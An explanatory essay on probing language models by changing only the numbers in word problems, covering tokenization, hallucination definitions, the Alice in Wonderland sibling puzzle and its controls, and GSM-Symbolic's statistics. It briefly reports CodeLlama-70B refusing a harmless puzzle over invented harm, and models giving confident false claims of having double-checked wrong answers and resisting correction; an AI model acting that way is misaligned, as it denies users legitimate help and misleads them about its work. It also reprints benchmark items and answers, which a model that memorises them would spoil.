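# Testing language models by changing only the numbers in a question: confident wrong answers and what they show about reading the input

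## What it means for a model to read the numbers in a question

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, computing at each step how likely every possible next piece is, given the text so far. These models now answer most school word problems correctly, and they explain their answers in fluent prose whether the answers are right or wrong. One way to investigate how a model reaches an answer is to change only the numbers in the question. The tester can work out how the correct answer should change and check whether the model's answer changes with it.

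These tests start from a template, which is a question with fixed wording and blanks for the numbers (and sometimes for the names). For example:

> Nina has [a] red marbles and [b] blue marbles. She gives away [c] red marbles. How many red marbles does she have left?

Filling the blanks with values makes an instance. With 9, 4 and 3, the right answer is 6. With 52, 38 and 17 it is 35, and with 640, 215 and 480 it is 160. The right answer is always a − c. The number of blue marbles doesn't affect it, though a model can go wrong by using that number. A short script can generate thousands of instances and their answers, as long as Nina never gives away more red marbles than she has.

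*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) represents a question as a pair (T, N), where T is the template and N is the ordered list of numbers. The template contains the operations O that the question requires and the surface wording S, which doesn't affect the arithmetic. The right answer is G = f_O(N), the result of applying the operations to the numbers. In the paper's example, Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, so G = 25.

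The notation separates the things a tester can vary. The model's answer should change when the new numbers change G, the correct answer, and stay at 25 when they don't, as with 10 trees and 15 more. A model that gets 12 + 13 right and 10 + 15 wrong is responding to something about the particular numbers, perhaps how often they appeared in its training text.

### How a number reaches the model

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and a model works on these rather than on digits as a person sees them. The number 347 may be one token or three. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) lists Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 among the models that treat it as one token, and Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 among those that split it into 3, 4 and 7.

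GPT-style tokenizers split longer numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left, so 1347 becomes 134 and 7. The 4 is then in the units place of its token, although it stands for forty in the full number. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which splitting numbers from the right, or into single digits, made arithmetic more accurate.

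Tokenization matters when two models get different scores. Baeumel and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three-digit addition. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, while those that had to produce the whole answer as one token did not, largely regardless of how the tokenizer split the numbers in the question. Small models trained only on three-digit sums are very different from commercial chatbots, but the result is a reason to ask about tokenizers. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning, only about 10% reported how the models they tested split numbers, although 69% compared models that split them differently.

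The model works only from its context, which includes the instructions, the question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and whatever it has already written in reply. It uses the context to compute a probability for each possible next token, and a separate step called sampling picks one. Greedy sampling always picks the most probable token. Other settings draw at random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are chosen.

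A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before its final answer, and it becomes part of the context that later tokens can build on. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, requesting only the number, and it answered 2 or 3. A model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, so it doesn't see most of the letters separately. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes a chain of thought, spelled the word out letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1.

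### Three ways to repeat a question

Someone who reports having asked a model "the same question again" may have done any of three things, and they test different abilities.

The tester can put each instance in a fresh conversation, so that nothing from one instance is in the context of the next. This tests whether the answer depends on the numbers in the question. Stolfo and colleagues generated 500 pairs of prompts for each template, gave the model each prompt by itself, and compared its answers across each pair.

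Putting the instances one after another in a single conversation is a different experiment, because the earlier questions and answers stay in the context and the model can copy from them. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) describes one mechanism that could do this, the induction head, a component that makes "Smith" more likely after "John" if "John Smith" has already appeared in the text. Every instance of the marble template ends in the same words, so such a mechanism would tend to repeat the number that followed those words last time. The earlier turns can also help if they contain correct working that the model can imitate. A wrong answer late in such a conversation may have nothing to do with how the model would answer the question if asked it alone.

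A tester can also run the identical prompt again, which measures only how consistent the answer is. Kalai and colleagues asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Wording varies much more often than substance. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) compared responses across sampling settings. The text from Llama models matched exactly only 34% of the time, but the classification of the response (correct, or one of several kinds of wrong) matched 85% of the time.

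Tests with changed numbers need these plain reruns as a baseline. Suppose a model gets every marble instance right 60% of the time, whatever the numbers. If it answers two instances once each, the chance that it gets exactly one right is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. An observer who saw it succeed with 52 and fail with 640 might conclude that large numbers confuse it, even though the numbers made no difference.

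### Hallucination, and why a wrong sum is a disputed case

People often call a confident wrong answer a hallucination. Broadly, the word means fluent, plausible output that is false or conflicts with the text in the model's context. Researchers have not agreed on a narrower definition. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They then sorted hallucinations into types by asking the same question again in different words and settings.

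One fairly stable distinction is between output that contradicts the text in front of the model and output that contradicts facts about the world. Either can happen without the other. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. If a model is asked where the document says the Games were held and answers "Paris", its answer is true of the world but contradicts the text. In a second example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Games. By late 2024 this answer is false, but it agrees with all the information the model had, so *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination. The paper uses the word only for output inconsistent with the context (intrinsic hallucination) or with the training data (extrinsic hallucination).

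Nina and her marbles are fictional, so only the question determines that she has 52 red ones. A model that answers as though she had 25 contradicts the question, but it doesn't get any fact about the world wrong.

A model might copy every number correctly, write 52 − 17, and give 45. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) would probably count this as a hallucination. It has a category for answers that do not follow from the model's own steps, and its example is algebra that is correct until the final line, which gives x = 4. *HalluGuard* (2026) applies the term more broadly. It treats reasoning errors as a type of hallucination and attributes to them about 98% of 1,985 wrong outputs on a set of competition mathematics problems. By contrast, *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) put 500 everyday calculations to five chatbots and traced 33% of the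 errors to calculation mistakes. It scored hallucination as a separate category, for invented data, constants or references.

The disagreement is about what a text contains. If a text contains everything that follows from it, the marble question contains the answer 35, and 45 contradicts it. If a text contains only what it states, 45 is a subtraction error but doesn't contradict the question. Either view is defensible, but a hallucination rate on a mathematics test means little unless readers know which view the scorers took. Calling an error a hallucination is also not much help in tracing its source, since the first view applies the term to both misread numbers and subtraction mistakes.

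### Four stages from the digits to the answer

"Reading the numbers" can mean at least four things, each of which depends on the ones before it. The table uses the example with 52 red marbles, 38 blue marbles and 17 given away to show each one failing separately.

| Stage | What has to happen | A failure | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The model has the values 52, 38 and 17 available and could repeat them back | 52 turns into 25 | 25 − 17 = 8 |
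| 2. Binding | Each number attaches to the right thing: 52 to red, 38 to blue | 38 attaches to red | 38 − 17 = 21 |
| 3. Operation | The model chooses to subtract 17 from 52 | It adds | 52 + 17 = 69 |
| 4. Calculation | The subtraction comes out right | The model borrows a ten and forgets to reduce the 5 | 45 |

The question about Mark's trees would not have revealed a binding failure, because a model that mixed up his 12 and his 13 would still give the correct answer, 25.

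Earlier papers have divided the work in similar ways. In *SMART*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) built separate tests for understanding a problem, setting it up, calculating and checking, following the mathematician George Pólya's account of how people solve problems. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) hand-sorted 601 wrong solutions from a small model into six types of error, which covered 93.5% of the cases.

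Their error types fit the four stages fairly well. One of their problems asks for the size of a class in which two-thirds of the students have brown eyes, half of those have black hair, and 6 students have both. The correct solution is 6 × 2 = 12, then 12 × 3/2 = 18. A model that replaces the 6 with an invented 8 gets 24. A model that uses a 2 from elsewhere in the problem in place of the 12 gets 3, and one that multiplies by 2 at the end instead of dividing gets 72. A slip in calculating 6 × 2 can lead to any answer. Misra and colleagues call only the invented 8 a "hallucination error", which is a narrower use of "hallucination" than any of those above.

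There is good evidence for the first stage from inside the models. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe, a small separate program that tries to recover a piece of information from a model's internal values. In most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tried, the probe recovered the value of whole numbers from 0 to 999 almost perfectly. Each of these numbers fits in one token, and the probe used the model's stored entry for that token, before any processing of the question. The value is therefore present at the start, but it may be lost before the model answers. *Teaching Autoregressive Language Models Complex Tasks By Demonstration* (2021), which tested a much weaker generation of models, reports a hand count of 91 wrong answers to division problems. In 12 of them, the model had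 copied the problem incorrectly in its first step.

Binding is harder to observe. Bogdan and Lindsey illustrate it with a red square and a blue circle: someone who registers "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" but not which goes with which has missed the point of the picture. They also found sentences that defeat many capable models. Told "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks", GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 struggled to say what Bob prepares, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro managed it. (The better-known Alice in Wonderland puzzle, about a girl's brothers and sisters, also depends on binding.)

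A model that matches the wrong items in its answer may still have made the right connection internally, so the error alone doesn't show that it failed to read the input. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight pairs of words, then a stretch of random tokens, then asked for the partner of one word. When the models answered wrongly, a probe of their internal state still picked out the correct partner about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a guess among the eight. Pushing the internal state towards the probe's reading raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points. These were open models of modest size, and the pairs were words, so it is unclear how far the finding carries over to numbers.

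At the third stage, a model can register the number and connect it to the right thing but still use it incorrectly. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) discusses a question that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking. They correctly treat 50 meters as a short distance, but the answer is wrong because the car has to get there too.

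*Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests the third and fourth stages separately. In one example, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A tester can ask the model for the answer (10), the expression without the answer (12 × 50/60), the same expression with letters in place of numbers, or the value of 12 × 50/60. Without a chain of thought, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models were better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. Writing out the steps raised accuracy on the calculation by 59 percentage points on average, but by only 18 on the expression with numbers and 7 on the one with letters.

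However, tests of a single stage can also depend on other skills. In Hou and colleagues' benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B set up only 9% of problems correctly but got 45% of the final answers right. The set-up test required it to write in a formal language for logic solvers, and a model can correctly choose to subtract without being able to express subtraction in that language. GPT-5 scored 93% on the set-up test.

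To test calculation, Kadlčík and colleagues gave models bare additions of two numbers below 500. The smallest OLMo 2 model got 22% of them wrong, and Phi 4 got none wrong. The researchers also checked whether the wrong sums involved numbers that their probe had failed to recover. For the smallest Llama 3 model, fewer than 5% did, and in the rest the probe could recover both numbers.

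## The Alice in Wonderland puzzle and its control questions

The best-known test with changed numbers needs almost no calculation. Its template is "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters ..." The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also her brother's sister. The number of brothers doesn't matter. Most language models of early 2024 usually got this wrong. The strongest ones got it right almost every time with some numbers and almost never with others.

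Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) introduced the puzzle in *Alice in Wonderland*, a preprint with a subtitle about a "Complete Reasoning Breakdown" in the leading models. Helmholtz then issued a press release, *AI study reveals dramatic LLMs reasoning breakdown* (2024), and a workshop version of the paper followed with a milder subtitle about "Severe Generalization and Basic Reasoning Deficits". The fullest account is the journal version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026). Its title refers only to deficits in generalization, which here means solving every instance of a template about equally well. The journal version also covers newer models and relies much more on control questions, which were not mentioned in the preprint's abstract.

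### The four variations

| Variation | Opening sentence | N (brothers) | M (sisters) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice has 3 brothers and she also has 6 sisters. | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| 2 | Alice has 2 sisters and she also has 4 brothers. | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | Alice has 4 sisters and she also has 1 brother. | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | Alice has 4 brothers and she also has 1 sister. | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Nezhurina and colleagues describe these as changes of number that leave the problem's structure and difficulty the same, but the order in which the siblings are mentioned also changes. Variations 1 and 4 mention the brothers first, while 2 and 3 mention the sisters first. Variations 3 and 4 have the same digits in the same places and differ only in which digit belongs to the brothers and which to the sisters.

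The researchers kept both numbers at 7 or below so that the family would be plausible. That allows 49 pairs of numbers, or 98 questions if either group can come first, so the four variations are a small sample, and not a random one. In the preprint, Nezhurina and colleagues say they arrived at the four after rounds of experimentation, because they wanted to stop models from reaching the right answer by luck through simple arithmetic on the two numbers in the question. Only variation 3 still allows this, since 4 + 1 gives the correct answer, 5.

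### Prompts, trials and correct-response rates

The models received each variation with several sets of instructions. The "standard" prompt asked for a solution and a final number in a fixed format. The "thinking" prompt also told the model to think carefully and double-check its path to the answer, and a second version added "step by step". The "restricted" prompt allowed only the answer, so the model couldn't write a chain of thought.

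Nezhurina and colleagues collected at least 30 responses for each combination of model, variation and prompt type. They estimated the correct-response rate as p̂ = X/n, where X is the number of right answers in n trials, with a standard deviation of √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). The plots show a Beta distribution with that mean and standard deviation, which is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. For some of the weaker models, they also read the correct responses and reclassified those that had reached the right number through wrong reasoning.

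If the success rate is one half, the standard deviation is about 9 percentage points with 30 trials and 6.5 with 60. A swing from near 0 to near 1 between two variations is much too large to be explained by chance. The formula works less well for rates near 0 or 1, because it assigns no uncertainty to a model that fails every time. A model with a true success rate of 9.5% has a one in twenty chance of failing 30 times in a row.

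The sampling temperature matters more. It was 0.1, so a model chooses its most probable token nearly every time. Suppose that a single token decides the answer, and that at a temperature of 1 the model would write the right number 55% of the time on one variation and 45% on another. At 0.1 those rates become about 88% and 12%. A small difference in how the model treats two questions can therefore produce a large difference in accuracy. When a model writes out several steps, many tokens contribute to the answer and the effect is harder to predict. The journal version reports control runs with other settings, which did not change the main pattern. Still, the rates describe behaviour at a low temperature, so a gap of 80 points doesn't measure how differently the model processed the two questions.

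### What the models of 2024 scored

GPT-4 is the clearest case. With 60 trials per variation, its rate fell close to 0 on variation 3 and rose to about 1 on variation 4 for all three types of prompt. These two questions contain the same digits in the same positions, so the tokenizer can't have split the numbers differently.

Across the four variations and the prompts that let the models show their working, GPT-4o averaged 0.589, Claude 3 Opus 0.507 and GPT-4 0.480. No other model in this comparison averaged above 0.4. When the restricted prompt is included, the three averages are 0.65, 0.43 and 0.37, so GPT-4o apparently did no worse when it had to answer at once. Llama 3 70B scored 0.05 on this second measure, despite scoring 93% on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. The older Llama 2 70B scored 0.30, with 57% on GSM8K. Command R+, which Cohere was promoting for business use,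 never got the puzzle right.

The most common wrong answer on the difficult variations was M, the number of sisters given in the question. On variation 3 with the thinking prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered either 4 or 5 in all of their 60 trials, and 4 was more common. Asking many times and taking the majority answer, a popular way to improve accuracy, would therefore have given the wrong answer.

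### The control questions

A model could answer "4 sisters" because it doesn't understand that siblings share siblings, doesn't notice that Alice is a girl, or can't do the addition in this setting. Nezhurina and colleagues wrote three easier questions to rule out these explanations. All three keep the template's opening sentence and change only the question after it.

| Control question | Right answer | What the model has to do | Explanation the control should exclude |
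|---|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N | Pick out the number of brothers and recognise that sisters share them | The model can't follow family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M | Treat brothers and sisters as siblings, and add | The model can't choose or perform an addition about a family |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 | Infer from "she" that Alice is a girl, and count her with her sisters | The model misses Alice's sex or leaves her out of a count |

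Each control has four variations whose right answers are again 7, 3, 5 and 2, and Nezhurina and colleagues ran 60 trials of each. Models that had scored close to 0 on the puzzle scored high on all three controls, and the large differences between variations mostly disappeared.

In the published response counts for the variation whose correct answer is 5, GPT-4o, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B always answered 5 when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has. When asked about siblings, GPT-4o and GPT-4 still always answered 5, but Claude 3 Opus sometimes answered 4 and Llama 3 70B sometimes answered 1 or 4. The smaller Llama 3 8B made a wider range of mistakes on both questions, though 5 was its most common answer.

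The journal version concludes that handling family relations, working out Alice's sex, parsing numbers and simple arithmetic "are all intact and not the cause for breakdown". By elimination, it attributes the failures to the models' inability to recognise when different instances share the same problem structure.

### Do the controls rule out misreading?

That conclusion goes beyond what the controls measured. Passing a control shows that a model can extract the right information from a sentence like this one, but the model may still have failed to do so on a particular attempt when it got the puzzle wrong.

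However, the argument is stronger for the first of the four stages set out earlier, having the numbers available at all. Language models of this type process text from left to right, so what they compute over the opening sentence can't depend on the question after it. If the puzzle and a control share an opening sentence word for word, a model that has the right numbers available in one also has them available in the other. Variation 3 meets this condition, because its opening sentence, "Alice has 4 sisters and she also has 1 brother", also opens one of the sibling questions and one of the questions about girls. GPT-4 almost always failed this variation, and a failure to register the 4 and the 1 is therefore a very unlikely explanation.

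Other control questions match the puzzle less closely. The question about the sister's brothers never uses the same pair of numbers as the puzzle. The question about girls uses the same pairs, but it always mentions the sisters first, so its wording differs from that of variations 1 and 4.

Even with an identical opening, the model can make a mistake later, when it retrieves a number and attaches it to someone. The sibling question can't detect this because, as with Mark's trees, swapping the two numbers leaves the sum unchanged. The other two controls can, and they show that models usually attach the numbers correctly when answering those questions. This is good evidence, though not proof, that they also do so in the puzzle.

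The failed responses themselves offer more direct evidence, and the examples that Nezhurina and colleagues print have different faults:

- Claude 3 Opus, given variation 3, restated correctly that Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother. It then reasoned that her brother must have the same number of sisters as she does. It had read the numbers properly and set up the problem wrongly.
- Llama 3 70B, told that Alice has four brothers and a sister, decided that the sister was Alice herself and answered 1. It had the right number but attached it to the wrong person.
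- Command R+, given the same family, wrote that Alice has four sisters and a brother. It had swapped the two numbers, which is exactly the kind of failure that the controls should have excluded.

The last example came from an unusual prompt that required three solutions with different results, which may have led the model to alter the question. One transcript also doesn't show how often this happens, but it is enough to show that misbinding contributed to some failures. Nezhurina and colleagues released all the raw responses, so anyone could count how many wrong answers begin by restating the family incorrectly.

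In an experiment that also supports this, Nezhurina and colleagues added the words "Alice is female" to the puzzle, and average accuracy rose even though the question already calls her "she". The control about girls suggests that models can infer Alice's sex from the pronoun, but if they did so reliably in the puzzle, the extra words should have made little difference. Adding words can change a model's answers for other reasons, though, and accuracy still differed between variations, with GPT-4o scoring close to 1 on variations 2 and 4 and far lower on 1 and 3.

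NuminaMath-7B, which won a competition in July 2024 by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level problems, scored close to 0 on the puzzle. It did much better on the controls, but its accuracy on the question about girls differed greatly between variations. The journal version treats this as more evidence of a generalization deficit, while also concluding that the model's basic operations are intact. These conclusions seem to conflict, because an operation isn't intact if the model can count Alice among the girls only with certain numbers.

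I think the most likely explanation for the stronger models is more specific than "failure to generalize".

None of the three controls makes the answer depend on a change of viewpoint. Alice's sister has the same number of brothers as Alice, so a model can ignore the switch between them and still be right. In the puzzle, switching from Alice to her brother adds one to the number of sisters, and Claude 3 Opus went wrong at that step. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) gives a similar explanation but reports no new trials. According to the paper, the model has to stop treating Alice as the person who has sisters and count her as one of her brother's sisters, but models fall back on memorised patterns instead. If so, the error is a failure of binding or set-up, depending on how those terms are defined, and not a failure to read the digits.

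### Objections to the argument from changing scores

The control questions are easier than the puzzle by design. They separately test several operations that the puzzle combines, so a model might manage each operation alone but fail to combine them. This could explain a low average, but not why GPT-4 succeeded with one set of numbers and failed with another, since both sets need the same combination.

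To check that the original wording wasn't to blame, Nezhurina and colleagues wrote two more templates of similar difficulty. In one, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, and the model must work out how many brothers Alice has from the number of Alice's sisters and Bob's brothers. The other replaces siblings with male and female friends. It also removes a possible objection to the original, which assumes that all the siblings share the same parents, by specifying that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. Nezhurina and colleagues found large swings in accuracy between variations of both templates. The Alice-and-Bob template always mentions its two groups in the same order, so order can't explain the swings there.

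In another version, Nezhurina and colleagues added 60 to every number, giving Alice 63 brothers and 66 sisters, for example. They report in the preprint that the swings persisted and that average accuracy fell for most models, although it rose for Llama 3 70B. The change also made two of the four questions ungrammatical ("61 brother" and "61 sister"), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of larger numbers.

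The claim that all variations are equally difficult is based on their shared formula, not on results from people. The journal version gives a lack of diversity in the variations as its main limitation. Four or six instances per template are too few to tell whether the size of M, the order of the groups or the singular "brother" makes a question hard for a model. The swings show that something irrelevant to the solution affects the answer, but they don't identify it.

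### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the possibility of a leak

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, shortly after the puzzle became public, and seemed to have solved it. In the preprint, Nezhurina and colleagues report a correct-response rate of 1 on every variation except the first, and similar results when Bob replaced Alice. But the model did badly on the Alice-and-Bob template, which they had not yet published when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released.

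Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original puzzle had leaked into Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data. To test whether a leak could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on generated instances of the original template, mixed with general instruction data. They report that the model's accuracy rose from near 0 to near 1 on most variations of the original, but that it still performed poorly on the Alice-and-Bob template. A leak would therefore be enough to explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores. Whether one occurred is unknown because Anthropic's training data is not public, and the journal version presents it as a hypothesis.

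### Reasoning models and harder versions

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Nezhurina and colleagues left the original puzzle and the Alice-and-Bob template out of the main comparison because both might have been in these models' training data. They used the friends template and two harder templates instead. The table shows some of the friends template results beside scores on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The models with "R1-Distilled" in their names were trained on chains of thought written by DeepSeek R1.

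| Model | Friends template | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 69.8% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 53.7% | 70.0% |
| o1-mini | 52.9% | 63.6% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.3% | 72.6% |

These averages combine very different results from different variations. Even so, most of the larger reasoning models scored far higher than conventional ones. Across the three templates, o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 0.7, while the conventional DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B averaged below 0.2. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also reports that distilled reasoning models were much more accurate on the friends template, though their accuracy still changed sharply from one variation to another.

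The first of the harder templates asks how many cousins Alice's sister has. Alice has M sisters and N brothers. An aunt on her mother's side, who has no children, has X nephews and nieces. An uncle on her father's side has Y nephews and nieces and K children of his own. Alice and her siblings are among the nephews and nieces on both sides, so the answer is:

(X − (M + N + 1)) + (Y − (M + N + 1) + K)

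With one sister, one brother, X = 6, Y = 5 and K = 2, this gives 3 + 4 = 7. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus all averaged below 0.2. OpenAI's o1-preview scored close to 1 on every variation, while its o1-mini scored close to 0 on most. R1-Distilled-Llama-70B scored nearly 1 on two of the variations and below 0.4 on another. The wording is harder than the original's, and the reader has to work out that "She also has 1 sister" refers to Alice's mother, not Alice.

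The second is about colleagues, and it comes closest to a pure change of number. Alice has 3 male and M female colleagues, who all work with one another. Bob's circle has two women and one other man. One of those women, Matilda, belongs to both circles, and the question is how many female colleagues she has. She works with Alice and M − 1 other women in Alice's circle and with one more woman in Bob's, so the answer is M + 1. Only M changes between variations. o3-mini was right more than 90% of the time with M = 1 and less than 10% of the time with M = 6. o1-preview was right more than 80% of the time with M = 1 and less than 60% with M = 6.

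The objection about word order doesn't apply to this result, but the result shows how hard it is to hold difficulty constant. When M = 1, Matilda is Alice's only female colleague, so there are no others to count. The formula is the same, but this case may be easier to work through. That could explain some of the fall from over 90% to under 10%, though the fall seems too large for it to explain everything.

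### Confident explanations for wrong answers

Many of the wrong answers came with persuasive but faulty explanations, which Nezhurina and colleagues call confabulations. After concluding that Alice's brother has 4 sisters, Claude 3 Opus added, "I've double-checked the reasoning and can't find any mistakes in the logic."

The thinking prompt included an instruction to double-check, which that sentence may partly echo. But when Nezhurina and colleagues used a different prompt to ask models for their confidence as precisely as possible, the models still mostly expressed high certainty in wrong solutions, with phrases such as "definitive answer". Some explanations had nothing to do with the question. CodeLlama-70B refused to answer on the grounds that answering might harm a person with Down syndrome, although the puzzle mentions no such person.

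Telling the models they were wrong seldom helped. In the preprint, Nezhurina and colleagues describe models that eagerly agreed to check their work and then failed to find the mistake. In the journal version, they emphasise that the models resisted changing their answers.

The evidence for overconfidence consists of general observations and quoted examples. It doesn't compare the confidence models expressed in right and wrong answers, so it can't show whether their stated confidence helped predict which answers were right. But it does show that a fluent explanation is a poor reason to trust an answer, even when the model says it has checked its work.

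### Models since 2025

The 2026 survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* still uses Claude 3 Opus's answer of 4 to the puzzle as an example of failure on a mathematical word problem. But that model dates from March 2024, and o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, the most prominent reasoning models in the journal version, date from January 2025. Their scores are no guide to how the models of late 2026 would do. Running the original puzzle on a current model wouldn't show much either. The question and its answer have been public for more than two years, so a useful rerun would need a new template.

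The closest recent evidence concerns riddles rather than changed numbers. When Llama 3 70B got the Alice puzzle wrong, it began by calling the puzzle "A classic lateral thinking puzzle!" and then answered as if it contained a trick, which it didn't. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested for this tendency by giving models some riddles with a trick and others without one. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the first kind right but only 30.1% of the second, and GPT-5.4 got 91.1% and 43.5%. Most of the models kept trying inventive solutions on questions that needed none. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with 97.8% and 91.1%. Models from early 2026 could still answer a plain question as if it had a trick, though Gemini's result suggests that language models can avoid this weakness.

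## GSM-Symbolic: school word problems with new numbers, and the dispute over its statistics

The Alice puzzle is an odd question tried with a handful of number pairs, so it is weak evidence about how models handle ordinary school problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) covered such problems by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each. This produced 50 sets of 100 questions, one from each template. The researchers, most of them at Apple, tested 25 models and concluded that the models imitate solutions from their training data and don't reason formally. Two other groups have since reanalyzed the statistics and found much weaker evidence for a general decline in accuracy.

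### Building the templates

One of the new questions describes a conference that starts with 29 engineers and 15 artists. After an hour a quarter of the people leave, and 27 engineers stay. How many artists are left? Of the 44 people, 33 remain, so the answer is 33 − 27 = 6.

The numbers a script puts into this template have to meet certain conditions. The starting total must be divisible by 4, the number of engineers who stay can't exceed the number who came, and the answer must lie between 0 and the original number of artists. For every template, Mirzadeh and colleagues marked the variables, gave each one a range of values or a list of names, and wrote down the conditions that keep the question and its answer sensible.

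Automated checks then confirmed that none of the original values remained in the template's text, and that those values met the conditions and produced the original answer. The researchers also read ten random instances of each template. After running the models, they reread any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

Each model received each question separately, after the same eight worked examples, and wrote out its steps. The researchers used greedy sampling for every model except OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, which didn't allow it. This meant that any difference in a model's results between two instances of a template came from the names and numbers rather than from random sampling.

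### Scores on the new questions

The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 25 models. The last two columns show results on versions of the test with extra clauses in the questions.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two further clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 53 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
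| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues emphasised how much scores varied across the 50 sets. Gemma 2 9B scored more than 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points. By their count, 21 of the 25 models had a score on the original questions that was on the high side of their scores on the new sets, often by more than one standard deviation. They suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data.

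GSM-Symbolic then changed the names and the numbers separately. With only new names, scores still varied from set to set, but their average stayed close to the original score. Changing only the numbers lowered the average and widened the spread, and changing the names too generally strengthened both effects. The names-only condition is a useful baseline because it shows how much scores vary when the arithmetic stays the same.

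GSM-Symbolic also tested longer questions. In a question about the price of a phone call, one added clause might cut the price again after 25 minutes, and a second might give a discount on bills above $10. Accuracy fell for most models, more steeply with the second added clause than with the first, and the spread of scores widened. An exception was o1-preview, which did about equally well at every length.

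Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred from these results that the models match patterns, aligning a question with similar ones from training and reproducing the steps that accompanied them. The researchers define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, and they argue that a school pupil who understood the mathematics wouldn't be confused by a new name in the problem.

### How far apart the sets would be by chance

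Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting any question right. On a set of 100 questions, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points. The highest and lowest of 50 independent scores typically differ by about 4.5 standard errors. The best and worst scores would therefore be about 18 points apart even if every set were equally hard. The reported gaps of 12 to 15 points are smaller than that.

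They are smaller because the 4 points are a ceiling, which a model reaches only if every template is equally hard for it. Suppose instead that it always solves 60 of the templates and has an even chance on the other 40. Its average is still 80%, but only the 40 uncertain templates can move its score. The standard error falls to √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 3.2 points, and the expected gap between the best and worst sets to about 14. If it always solved 80 templates and never solved the other 20, every set would score exactly 80. In general, for a test of n templates with chances of success pᵢ that average p̄, the variance of the score is

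[p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(pᵢ)] / n

so the more the templates differ in difficulty, the less the sets vary.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) raised this objection within weeks after the paper appeared. They used each model's score on the original questions to calculate the range of scores that chance alone would allow. For the models with published plots, the spread of scores across the new sets fell within that range. They also noticed that the actual spread was narrower than their calculation implied, and said the likely reason was that the templates differed in difficulty.

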